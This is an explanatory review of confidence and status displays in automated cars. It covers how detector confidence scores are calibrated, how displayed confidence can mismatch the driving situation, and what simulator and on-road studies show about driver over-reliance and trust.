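# Showing drivers an automated driving system's confidence: legal liability and over-reliance

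## What a confidence display tells a driver

A confidence display in a car shows the automated driving system's estimate of how well it can handle the current situation. For example, a car might be steering and braking itself on a motorway when it enters a bank of fog. The cameras can no longer detect the far end of the lane lines, so the estimate falls and a bar on the dashboard drops from high to medium. The car keeps driving, without sounding an alarm or asking the driver to do anything. How the driver should respond to the drop depends on what they were responsible for before the fog, which depends on the level of automation.

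### Level 2, Level 3 and the takeover request

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the car can drive under all conditions. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed while the driver watches the road the whole time, ready to take control at once. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the British Department for Transport's review of 59 studies, gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. The driver remains responsible for safe driving even with their hands off the wheel. BMW's Autobahn Assistant lets drivers let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h but still requires their full attention, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a German news report of February 2026. The industry often calls such systems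 "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but the driver's task is the same as in any other Level 2 system.

At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. Mercedes-Benz sold such a system, Drive Pilot, in the United States for divided highways at up to 40 mph. The *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), Mercedes-Benz's owner's manual for the 2025 car, suggests playing videos on the central screen while the system drives. It calls the person in the driver's seat the "fallback-ready user".

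A takeover request is the system's signal that the driver must resume control. In the Mercedes, lights on the steering wheel pulse red, a tone sounds and the driver display shows an instruction to take full control. If the driver does nothing, the tones come faster and the seat belt tightens. After at most ten seconds, the car brakes briefly as a last warning, switches on its hazard lights and stops. If the system detects a limit well in advance, the lights turn yellow first to give the driver some notice.

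Some Level 2 cars warn the driver when automated steering fails, but a driver cannot count on a warning. When Tesla's system can no longer steer, a chime sounds and the screen shows that self-driving is aborting. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, tells drivers to take over steering immediately when this happens. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, reviewed the interfaces of several Level 2 cars and found that some dropped out of automated steering with only a change of icon. They explain that Level 2 systems fail at fairly unpredictable moments, which rules out a timely warning. The driver therefore has to monitor constantly, which can be rather demanding even though people buy these systems in order to relax.

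Few cars currently offer Level 3 automation. BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026, as Mercedes had from the revised S-Class, and heise gives weak demand as a reason in both cases. S&P Global (2026) adds that the systems were of limited use and regularly switched themselves off. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW is still developing the technology, and Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto. China approved its first two Level 3 models for pilot use in December 2025, one of them for congested traffic at no more than 50 km/h (TechNode, *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving*, 2025). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, with pickups and other SUVs to follow (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving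 Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). For now, though, the driver in the fog is most likely in a Level 2 car and should have been watching the road all along.

### Four signals that resemble it

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how well it can handle what is happening now. Some designers invert the estimate and show it as uncertainty. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a paper on signals between automated cars and pedestrians, gives the example of a system with low confidence in its reading of a road sign or of a pedestrian's intention. Its uncertainty is then high, and a human may need to step in. The estimate can concern a single judgement, as in this example, but it can also concern one function, such as lane keeping, or the whole drive. A driver who sees only a bar cannot tell which of these it describes.

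Cars already have many other displays that a driver could take for a sign of confidence. The most common is a status display, which shows whether a function is on, off, available or detecting something. Carsten and Martens describe a Volvo and a Mercedes in which a green steering-wheel icon turned grey when the function was on but not working properly, and a Tesla and a BMW that drew the lane lines in colour once the cameras had found them. Coloured lines show that the system has the input it needs, but not whether the car will hold its lane through the next bend. Carsten and Martens note that cars often show the markings as detected and drive out of the lane anyway. Drivers tend to assume that a system that is on is working well and will warn them if that changes.

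By comparison, a takeover request clearly means that the driver must drive now. But it gives no information before that point, so a system that is coping easily looks the same to the driver as one that is just short of its limit. The absence of a request also does not prove that all is well. Mercedes-Benz warns that in rare cases Drive Pilot may not react to contact from another road user, and so may not prompt the driver at all. The medium bar in the fog gives the driver some information about how the system is coping before any request, but it is vague about what the driver should do.

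Tesla's touchscreen shows the road and the vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles that the system has detected, and highlights the ones the system is currently responding to. The picture does not show how certain each detection is or whether the car will respond well, and it omits any cyclist the cameras missed. Drivers could find such omissions only by comparing the screen with the road, object by object. Even then, they could not be sure that the system had missed an absent object, because Tesla cautions that the picture may not include everything the system takes into account. Carsten and Martens thought such a display better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene.

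The last of the four is the countdown. Drive Pilot shows the maximum remaining distance to an event that will restrict it, such as a tunnel or a stretch of road where it may not operate; other designs could count down minutes. A reading of three kilometres means that the system has identified a limit three kilometres ahead. The distance is a maximum because the system may be unable to cope for that long, for example if fog arrives after three hundred metres.

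### Forms that researchers have tried

The bar in the opening scene is one of the older designs. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main ones. Helldin's group used abstract bars. Beller's group used a simple symbol with human features, on the theory that people read uncertainty in a person faster than on a gauge. *Uncertainty on Display* records that others have used a heart-rate indicator to show the system's confidence from moment to moment. The same paper describes showing a probability, the most literal approach, as the usual one. A percentage looks more exact than a three-step bar, though the estimate it is based on may be no better.

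A driver has to look at a screen to see any of these. In *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, Kunze (2019) started with a human-like symbol in the instrument cluster and then looked for something less demanding. One result was a peripheral display, which a driver can notice without looking straight at it. Kunze also explored a seat that signals uncertainty through touch. LED strips suit the same purpose, although the ones Colley and colleagues mention showed where the car was about to go rather than the system's confidence.

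Other designs use augmented reality to overlay the signal on the driver's view of the road. Kunze asked people to sort visual effects for these displays from low to high uncertainty, and they ordered changes of hue and effects based on animation most consistently. An earlier project by Colley's group coloured in the parts of the scene that the software had recognised, because bars and faces show that the system is unsure but not what it is unsure about. That matters little in fog, which the driver can see, but it matters a good deal when the problem is a half-hidden trailer on an otherwise clear road.

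### What production cars show instead

The manuals for the two systems closest to the subject describe none of these designs. Mercedes-Benz's 2025 Drive Pilot manual describes coloured lights, the remaining distance and the takeover request, but no graded estimate of confidence. The company's web page for owners, *Steering Wheel Light Information*, explains the colours. White means that conditions are right for switching the system on, steady turquoise means that it is active and the driver may turn to other activities, and yellow means that the driver will need to take control soon. Yellow signals an approaching limit, such as the end of the approved road, and the system may be driving perfectly well when the light comes on, so the colours are not a scale from good to bad.

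In fog, this car displays a message that the camera's view is reduced, but it doesn't show a medium level of confidence. According to the manual, rain, snow, fog, dirt or a misted windscreen can cause the message, and driving systems may be temporarily unavailable. Bad weather may also prevent the driver from starting Drive Pilot or require them to take over immediately.

Tesla's manual, as it stood in July 2026, describes a steering-wheel icon that is grey when the system is available and blue when it is driving. It also describes the traffic picture, the abort message and alerts for a blocked camera, but again no graded display of confidence. The information about fog is elsewhere, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, where Tesla warns that poor visibility "can significantly degrade performance". Tesla lists ten other kinds of trouble there, from construction zones to debris,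 and describes them as only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A Tesla driver entering fog may well see a blue wheel and have to remember the warning. These two manufacturers are only part of the market, but they cover a prominent Level 2 system and one of the few Level 3 systems that reached customers.

### What an interface should do, and the case for showing confidence

Confidence displays can be judged against six goals that Carsten and Martens set for the interface of an automated car. It should help drivers understand what the system can do and is doing, match their trust to its abilities, keep their attention at the level the automation requires, avoid surprising them, make them comfortable, and be easy to use. These goals conflict. A detailed traffic picture comforts drivers and raises their trust, but it also takes their eyes off the road. Carsten and Martens therefore want minimal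 displays at Level 2, preferably projected into the driver's forward view, and allow richer ones at Level 3 and above.

On trust and surprise, Carsten and Martens asked for four further qualities. Drivers should be able to observe what the system senses and predict whether it will cope, driver and system should each be able to influence the other, and information should come early enough to act on. Status icons help drivers observe what the system senses, while a confidence display is meant to help them predict whether it will cope. Carsten and Martens considered such a display, a "health bar" for the car's technical reliability, but were sceptical because a failing system may not reliably detect its own failure, and a correct reading can be wrong two milliseconds later. They preferred to let drivers switch the system on only where it works, and to make any loss of reliability impossible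 to miss by using sound, slowing the car or even deliberately worsening its lane keeping. Their objection is strongest for sudden failures. Fog is an easier case, since the Mercedes already detects when its camera's view is reduced.

A driver supervising an automated car needs to know when it is likely to need help, because nobody can give full attention for hours to a machine that is working well. Kunze compares being driven by an old friend who drives well with being driven by a nervous young stranger. Most people would relax with the friend and watch the road closely with the stranger. An automated car may resemble the friend in clear weather and the stranger in fog, but the driver can't see the difference. Manuals usually list the system's limits, but Kunze argues that drivers cannot be expected to memorise limits that even the developers may not fully know. The Department for Transport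 review found that drivers frequently overestimate how well Level 2 systems handle adverse conditions. A confidence reading that falls as fog thickens would warn drivers when they can act on it.

If a confidence display does not match the driving situation, the manufacturer may be liable for any resulting harm. Drivers may rely on the display too much and leave the driving to the system in situations it cannot handle. They may also watch the display when they should be watching the road.

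## How the displayed confidence can differ from the driving situation

The displayed confidence can be too high or too low. In fog, the bar might stay at high while the car is losing track of the lane. This false reassurance gives the driver no cue to step in when the car most needs them. The bar might also drop to low while the car is keeping its lane well, which is a false warning. One false warning takes little more than a moment's attention, but drivers may discount a display that produces many of them, or switch it off. Either kind of mismatch can originate in how the software calculates its confidence, before anything reaches the dashboard.

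### Where the number comes from

Most research on monitoring a car's perception starts with the object detector, the neural network that finds cars, people and other objects in camera images or laser scanner (lidar) data. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a label such as "person" and a score between 0 and 1. Training the network does not guarantee that a detection with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, warn that such scores are often poorly calibrated and can mislead.

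Another approach is to produce several answers and see how far they agree. Engineers can train several copies of a network from different random starting points, or run one copy several times with parts of it randomly switched off. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on a standard set of city driving scenes, using six copies and six runs. Neither gave better scores than the plain detector, because the step that merged the answers tended to lump neighbouring objects together. A car can also check whether its sensors agree, for example whether the lidar and the camera find the same objects.

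A check for unfamiliar input measures how closely the current scene resembles the training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues do this inside the network, treating an input's score with more caution if few training examples lie near it. Sensor-health monitors check the equipment instead of the scene and can produce warnings like the Mercedes message about a reduced camera view. A General Motors patent by Tsimhoni, Degani and colleagues describes a display of confidence in the car's driving plan. The processor calculates that confidence at least partly from the sensed environment, so errors in perception can carry over into it.

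The designer of a single bar has to combine the confidence scores for many objects into one value. If the bar shows the average, high scores for twenty clearly visible parked cars can hide a low score for one pedestrian. Showing the lowest score instead avoids this problem, but any distant, indistinct object can then lower the bar.

### Score calibration

A detector's scores are calibrated if detections with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right 90% of the time, those with 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on. In symbols, for every value *p* between 0 and 1:

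P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), no practical system achieves this perfectly, so engineers measure how far the scores are off. They sort the detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

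ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total number of detections, accₘ is the share of detections in bin m that were correct, and confₘ is their average confidence score.

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects. Sixty of them have an average score of 0.90, but only 48 (0.80) are right. The other forty have an average score of 0.50, and 22 (0.55) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the scores are off by eight percentage points on average. The high scores are too high and the low scores too low, but the formula ignores the direction. A display using these scores could therefore produce both false reassurance and false warnings, and nobody could tell from the 0.08 alone which was more common.

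*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weighting stops a bin with few detections from distorting the result. It also recommends checking the largest gap, here 0.10, where large errors would be dangerous. For cars, an average can hide large errors in rare conditions. If 1% of the test detections come from fog and their scores are 40 points too high, they add at most 0.4 points to the overall error. Good calibration also does not guarantee a useful display. If a system copes 90% of the time, a bar stuck at 90% is perfectly calibrated but does not show the driver when to worry.

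A calibrated confidence score can be a poor guide to safety. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only, then tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. At night, the three from the YOLO family of fast detectors had a calibration error of about 0.014, slightly lower than on clear days, but their detection accuracy fell by 53% to 58%.

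Both results can be true because calibration error covers only the objects the detector reports. When the newest of the three YOLO models reported a person, it was right 75% of the time on clear days and 74% at night. But the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. At night, a bar based on its scores could describe every reported pedestrian accurately while the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the pedestrians present.

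### Why calibration fails in new conditions

Some detectors become less well calibrated in bad conditions. In the same experiment, the calibration error of DETR, a detector with a different architecture, rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. Engineers usually try to correct confidence scores after training by running the detector on new labelled images and learning an adjustment, such as showing 0.80 whenever the raw score is 0.90. This works as long as the car meets conditions like those in the images. If detections with a raw score of 0.90 are right only 60% of the time in heavy snow, the corrected score will still be 0.80.

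Beemelmanns and colleagues found that one standard correction cut the calibration error of a lidar detector's confidence scores from 15.5% to 1.9% on ordinary test scenes. When they artificially corrupted the sensor data in ten ways, the error of the corrected scores rose to 7.1%. This was far below the 22.5% error of the uncorrected scores, but nearly four times the error on ordinary scenes. Adding their check for unfamiliar input only reduced it to 6.9%. The check helped more when they trained a camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

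The correction is hard to redo on the road because nobody labels which of the car's detections were right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that confidence scores become too high or too low depending on the type and size of the object. Some evidence suggests that the error leans towards false reassurance. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that methods for adapting a network to a new setting without labels still relied on data from the old setting, which made their estimates of accuracy too optimistic.

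### Mismatches that better calibration would not remove

A driver who sees 90% probably wants to know whether the car will get round the next bend or stop for the pedestrian. The score may mean only that the box around a detected object has the right label and roughly the right position. Mahin and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its box and the true box overlapped by more than half of the area they cover together. When Beemelmanns and colleagues also took into account how accurately each box located its object, the calibration error of their corrected camera detector was 22.9% instead of 3.0%. Neither figure measures whether the car would brake in time. Polestar warns owners that the animated surround view in its driver display cannot perfectly depict the road and that they should not rely on it.

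An object that the detector misses has no score, so it cannot lower the displayed confidence. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a lidar detector's own scores could identify the moments when it had missed a road user. The scores achieved 0.436 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They probably did worse than chance because the detector misses more objects in busy scenes, which also contain more objects that it detects with high scores. A confidence bar based on the highest score could therefore rise as the street became more difficult.

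The reading can also arrive too late. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. It assumes a tracker, software that remembers objects from one camera frame to the next, which drops the car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five further misses lead to a crash. A display that relied on the tracker would show the car as detected throughout the nine misses. At ten frames a second, the driver would then have half a second to react.

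Thresholds and smoothing can hide a drop in confidence even when the software calculates it promptly. If a bar changes from high to medium at 0.70, it doesn't show a fall from 0.95 to 0.71. Designers may also average recent readings to stop the bar from flickering. Suppose a display averages the last ten readings and switches to low below 0.60. If the raw value falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and stays there, the average falls by 0.06 with each reading and crosses the threshold at the sixth. A drop that lasts only four readings never appears. Without averaging, the display would show that drop, but it would also flicker with every harmless change. A US investigation of Tesla's degradation alerts raises similar questions about delayed or missing alerts.

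### A test of lane-detection displays on the road

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Silence Is Not Assurance*, is the first to check a production car's lane-detection display in real driving. They studied lane keeping assist, which helps steer the car to keep it between the lane markings. In the US, 86% of model year 2023 cars had it. Its status display shows whether the system has detected the markings.

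The recordings came from rental cars around Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers' drives across the United States. Yang and colleagues used a subset that focuses on driving where lane keeping is difficult. After screening, they had 39,800 seconds of driving from 13 car models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. A device on the windscreen filmed the road with its own camera and recorded the confidence that its vision software, openpilot, assigned to the lane lines. Yang and colleagues treated confidence below 0.5 as low.

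The researchers could not see what the carmakers' software perceived, and nobody could be certain whether the markings were visible in each second. They therefore used a method from medical research for cases where no test for a disease is fully reliable. It treats several signals as imperfect tests for the same hidden condition, which here was that the markings had become hard to perceive. The signals were the car's display, the confidence of the independent vision system, and whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds. The method uses the pattern of agreement among these signals to estimate how common the condition is and how often each signal detects it.

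The model classed 13% of the seconds as degraded. The display reported the lane as not detected in 47% of them, while the independent system's confidence was low in 80%. The results varied widely by make:

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds that the display reported (sensitivity) | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Other seconds correctly shown as "detected" (specificity) | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
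| "Not detected" reports that were right | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report at any point | about 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |

An episode here is a period of at least two seconds in which the independent system's confidence stayed low. The display gave no warning in half of the episodes. When it did give one, the median delay was zero seconds, so late warnings explain little of the false reassurance in these cars.

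The display's response to faded lane markings also varied by make. Hyundai and Honda cars showed markings as lost more often where the paint had faded. Toyota and Lexus cars showed them as lost less often on faded markings (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%), partly because the display seemed to switch back to "detected" sooner when the paint was faded. The vehicle model predicted the display's behaviour better than the driving conditions did, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the makers' rules for reporting a lost lane account for part of the difference.

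They then looked at what the car did after each second in which the display showed "detected" but the independent system had low confidence. The driver was already steering in 78% of these seconds, mostly through a sharp turn, and was leaving the steering to the car in the other 22%. In that second group, after allowing for differences in speed, bends and vehicle model, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than it did when the driver was not steering and both signals indicated that the lane was visible. The car moved sideways by more than 50 cm in 46% of these cases, compared with 6% when the signals agreed. On straight roads the figures were 36% and 3%.

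Some of that movement may be measurement error, because the lateral position came from the same vision software whose confidence was low. But the difference was about as large on roads with clear markings and in daylight, when the software's readings are most reliable. The difference is evidence that silence and wandering occur together, though it does not show that the display caused the wandering.

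The 47% is also an estimate, with no ground truth to check it against. The model's hidden condition closely followed the independent system's confidence, so a "degraded" second is largely one that was difficult for openpilot. A carmaker's camera might have detected the lines well in that same second. But two cameras facing the same glare may fail together, which would make the display look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues allowed for shared errors, the estimate for all cars fell to between 39% and 45%. The comparison between makes is weaker still, because the cars drove on different roads and Honda's figures come from 80 one-minute clips of one car model.

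All of these results concern a status display. A graded confidence bar might have dropped partway during some of the seconds when the icon showed "detected", but its designers would still have to decide how much doubt to show and when.

### How rare trouble changes the meaning of a warning

Yang and colleagues expect a smaller share of warnings to be right in routine driving, where trouble is rarer. Their figures allow a rough calculation. The table shows 10,000 seconds of driving with a display that catches 47% of degraded seconds and correctly shows "all well" in 84% of the others:

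| | 13% of seconds degraded | 1% of seconds degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded, and the display warns | 611 | 47 |
| Degraded, and the display shows "all well" | 689 | 53 |
| Adequate, but the display warns | 1,392 | 1,584 |
| Adequate, and the display shows "all well" | 7,308 | 8,316 |
| Share of warnings that are right | about 30% | about 3% |
| Share of "all well" readings that are right | about 91% | over 99% |

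The display detects trouble equally well in both columns. The easier roads have less trouble to detect, so false warnings far outnumber correct ones. A driver who looked up at every warning there would find nothing wrong 97 times out of 100.

The figure of over 99% for "all well" is weak evidence of a good display, because a light permanently stuck on "all well" would be right 99% of the time on the same roads. A manufacturer could truthfully quote such a figure even if its display missed more than half of the degraded seconds, so anyone judging a display also needs to know what share of those seconds it flags.

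The calculation assumes that the display makes errors at the same rates on easy roads as on difficult ones, so it may understate the display's reliability. Fewer false warnings would greatly increase the share of warnings that are right. At the rates estimated for the Honda, the display would warn in 79% of degraded seconds and give no warning in 98% of the others. About 29% of its warnings would then be right, even if only 1% of seconds were degraded.

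### What better monitoring and cautious thresholds cost

Honda's display caught more degraded seconds and gave fewer false warnings, which suggests that some mismatch can be avoided without a trade-off. Better monitors can also detect failures that don't show up in the confidence scores. Yatbaz and colleagues built one that tracks activity inside the lidar detector over several frames. It scored 0.704 on the measure where the detector's own confidence had scored 0.436.

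That is a real improvement, but catching most of the failures still meant many false alarms. When the monitor flagged half of the frames with a missed road user, it also flagged 24% of the frames without one. When it flagged 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of those without. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so at the 95% setting fewer than one in five alarms would have been correct. Monitors for camera detectors have the same weakness to varying degrees. The one that Keser and Knoll developed overlooked 3% of faulty frames with one combination of detector and dataset, and 21% with another.

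Manufacturers can also make the detector more cautious by keeping objects with lower scores. Taylor and colleagues found that a detector using a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to keep misses at or below 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. These false detections occur in the software and are not dashboard warnings, but a display that responded to all of them would hardly ever show high confidence.

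Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the balance openly. Suppose that a missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, and that a possible object has a probability *p* of being real. Ignoring it has an expected cost of λ*p*, while keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Keeping it is the better choice whenever

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a real hazard is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should respond to any possible hazard that has at least a 5% chance of being real. The same reasoning could determine when a confidence display warns the driver, based on the probability that the system is in trouble. The manufacturer would have to decide how many false warnings are as bad as one missed failure. The rule would also work only where the probability is well calibrated, which it may well not be in unfamiliar weather.

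## Whether drivers rely too much on displayed confidence

A driver over-relies on an automated car by leaving the driving to it in a situation it cannot handle, such as fog that makes it lose track of the lane. This behavior differs from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) uses Lee and See's definition, under which people trust an automated system if they expect it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on things they do not trust. For example, a tired driver may let the car steer through roadworks despite feeling uneasy.

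Relying on the car is justified when the car can handle the situation and the driver does whatever the level of automation still requires. A Level 3 driver who watches a film on an approved motorway relies on the car heavily but justifiably. A Level 2 driver who does the same is complacent, because they have stopped supervising on the assumption that all is well. This may cause no harm on an easy road, but if fog arrives and the driver keeps watching the film, their complacency becomes over-reliance.

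### Relying on the car or on the display

Drivers without a confidence display judge how well the car is driving by watching the road and feeling how the car moves. A display lets them watch a confidence bar instead, or look at a phone and wait for the bar to drop. When it drops in fog, these drivers may take the wheel sooner than they would have without the display, and so rely less on the car. But on the clear stretch before the fog, they were relying on the display to alert them to problems. If the bar stays high while the car loses the lane, they won't be watching the road.

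A confidence display can therefore make drivers rely less on the car but more on the display itself. An experiment that measures only how fast drivers respond to correct readings will detect the benefit but not the harm of relying on the display when it is wrong.

In one of the earliest experiments, Helldin's group (2013) had 59 people ride through snow in a simulated automated car and showed some of them bars indicating how well the system could cope. Those drivers took over faster when they had to and trusted the car less, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away may have been sensible, since the bars gave them good reason to do so when the reading was high. The experiment does not show what they would have done if the bars had stayed high in the thickest snow.

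### Other early experiments

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller's group tested their human-like uncertainty symbol in a simulator. Drivers did other tasks while the car drove itself with varying reliability. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes). They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew better that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more than drivers without the symbol did. In another simulator test, drivers with a confidence display for automatic speed control also braked sooner after a failure.

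The advantage of a reliability display may depend on whether drivers can see signs of a possible failure. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, compared a continuous reliability display with a takeover request that came six seconds before a failure. Both helped drivers more than no display did. When there were clues outside the car that a failure might follow, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the request.

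A confidence value can also slow drivers' decisions. In *Can you rely on me?*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) had 49 people ride in a simulated car that could not predict with certainty what a pedestrian would do. The car displayed whether it intended to stop or drive on, and participants could enter their own decision. They took longer to decide when the display included a confidence value, and longest when the value was low. They also trusted the system less and found it harder to use. The delay may have occurred because participants had to consider the value while already making a decision, whereas the signal in the earlier experiments gave drivers advance warning of possible trouble.

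### Why trust rose in some experiments and fell in others

Uncertainty displays raised drivers' trust in the system in Beller's experiment and lowered it in Helldin's, a conflict that Colley and colleagues also point out. Both could be good results, because trust calibration is the fit between a driver's trust and what the system can do. A good display should lower trust that is too high and raise trust that is too low. If drivers expect a car to cope with 90% of snowy stretches, an accurate display should lower their trust when the car copes with only 60% and raise it when the car copes with 98%. A change in average trust means little unless the researchers also know how much trust was warranted.

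The questionnaires may also have measured different opinions. After seeing several accurate warnings, a driver may think less of the car's ability in snow but more of the car as a whole, because it warns of its limits. The score then depends on which opinion the driver has in mind. The displays also differed, and drivers may respond differently to a row of bars than to a face.

Sometimes a display does not change trust. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues gave 48 drivers one of two displays in a simulator. One group saw a plain icon showing that the system was on. For the other group, the icon turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the system had difficulty with something, such as faded lane lines or a motorcycle ahead. The groups did not differ in average trust or in how well they understood the system.

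The quality of the driving did affect trust. Each participant drove twice with a Level 3 system that wandered in its lane or followed too closely when it met these difficulties, and twice with a more capable system that did not. Trust in the weaker system fell between the first and second drives. After the second drives, trust averaged 3.28 out of 7 for the weaker system and 3.65 for the stronger one. Drivers could evidently learn something about the car's limits from how it drove.

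Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee safer driving. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen used augmented reality to show drivers what the car could sense. The drivers adjusted their trust better and liked the displays, but the displays had no major safety benefits.

More recent work has tried to tune displays to the people who use them. In a 2026 online study, Colley and colleagues showed 74 people visualizations of what a driverless car detects and plans. Software adjusted the design according to their ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort and other qualities. People whose designs it kept adjusting over three days gave better ratings on all of these qualities. This is useful for passengers who never have to take over driving. In a Level 2 car, however, a display tuned for higher trust could make over-reliance worse, because the ratings do not measure whether the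 car deserves that trust.

### Drivers who waited for the display

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, provides some of the best evidence that drivers rely on a display. In their experiment, each of 48 drivers used a simulated Level 2 car with one of three displays. The basic display showed only which functions were on.

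The capability display drew up to four green bars on the road ahead. Four bars meant that the car could stop safely even if the vehicle in front came to a sudden stop. Fewer bars meant that it could stop safely only if that vehicle braked more gently. If the car could not handle a hazard, the bars turned red, and a brake symbol and beeps signalled that the driver had to take over. The bars showed a calculated braking limit rather than a general estimate of confidence, but drivers could use them in much the same way. The third display added a small map of the surrounding traffic to these signals.

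Participants could do a word-search task on a touchscreen whenever they liked, and a small payment encouraged them to do it while still putting safety first. Each driver met eight hazards that an attentive person could see coming. In one, a car in the right-hand lane closed in on a slow truck and might soon pull out. A driver who noticed this could slow down, or at least move a foot towards the brake, before the car's indicator came on. The automation could handle four of the hazards, and the other four required the driver to act.

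| Compared with the basic display | Capability display | Capability display with traffic map |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of acting or preparing before the hazard was obvious | About a quarter as high | 2.6 times as high |
| Share of time looking at the word task once the first clue was visible | Higher | Lower |
| Trust on a seven-point scale | 1.6 points higher | 0.9 points higher |
| Shortest gap to the vehicle ahead when the driver had to act | Longer | Longer still |
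| Shortest gap when the car could cope alone | Shorter | No clear difference |

The 16 drivers with the capability display met 128 hazards in total and never intervened early. Some got ready to, which suggests that they saw the problem and chose to wait for the request. The group was also the slowest to look at the clues on the road. He and colleagues conclude that these drivers may have over-relied on the automation.

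The drivers clearly relied on the display, but it is less clear that they relied on it too much. Waiting for a takeover request worked in the experiment, where every request was correct and these drivers kept a longer gap in the dangerous situations than drivers with the basic display. He and colleagues warn that waiting would be unsafe in a real car, where requests are not perfectly reliable, but they did not test a failed request.

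The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the takeover requests. The requests may have done more than the bars to make drivers wait, since a driver who expects beeps has less reason to keep checking. Hopkins's results fit this explanation, because when failures were predictable, her continuous display led to earlier takeovers than a request did. But she used different displays and events, so the comparison is only suggestive.

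### When the information is wrong

The effects of a wrong confidence reading depend on the kind of mistake. Drivers mainly learn from false warnings to wait. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016), 34 volunteers took a 32-minute simulated motorway drive with 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane. A notice of reduced confidence meant that drivers should be especially alert, but did not have to take over. Some participants got notices that matched the failures perfectly, while others got many notices that were not followed by a failure.

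Drivers were least likely to take over in advance when the notices were often wrong and they could not see why the car would drift. Some of them also responded later. There were fewer late responses with perfectly matched notices. Drivers still judged the notices useful and acceptable in both cases, so a manufacturer relying on customer satisfaction could miss the problem. The effect could be much stronger on easy roads, where perhaps 3% of warnings are right.

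Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, tested both false warnings and false reassurance. Sixty-one people took a 35-minute motorway ride in a simulator with a strip of lights around the cabin. Green meant normal driving, and orange meant the car had detected a potential problem it could manage. For about half the participants, the lights turned orange four times when nothing was there and stayed green twice when the car had to brake, once for a slow truck and once for a deer.

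These mistakes had no clear effect on trust, but after false alerts, people rated their understanding of the car about 16 to 25 points lower on a 100-point scale than during normal driving with a green light. Trust fell when the car drove badly. At one point it zigzagged because it could not detect the lane markings, and trust scores were then 17 to 26 points lower.

When the lights turned orange for no reason, participants looked up from what they were doing and watched the road more. In interviews afterwards, many said the alerts had made sense to them, for instance because there must have been something they had not seen. They had relied on the display in place of their own judgement, though in this case the only effect was some extra attention.

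The false green lights were a weaker test. Participants' gaze changed about as much during those events as when the lights correctly turned orange, probably because the car was braking hard. The car also handled both the truck and the deer by itself, and when it zigzagged, the lights were orange for everyone. Manchon and colleagues therefore never showed a reassuring light while the car was failing.

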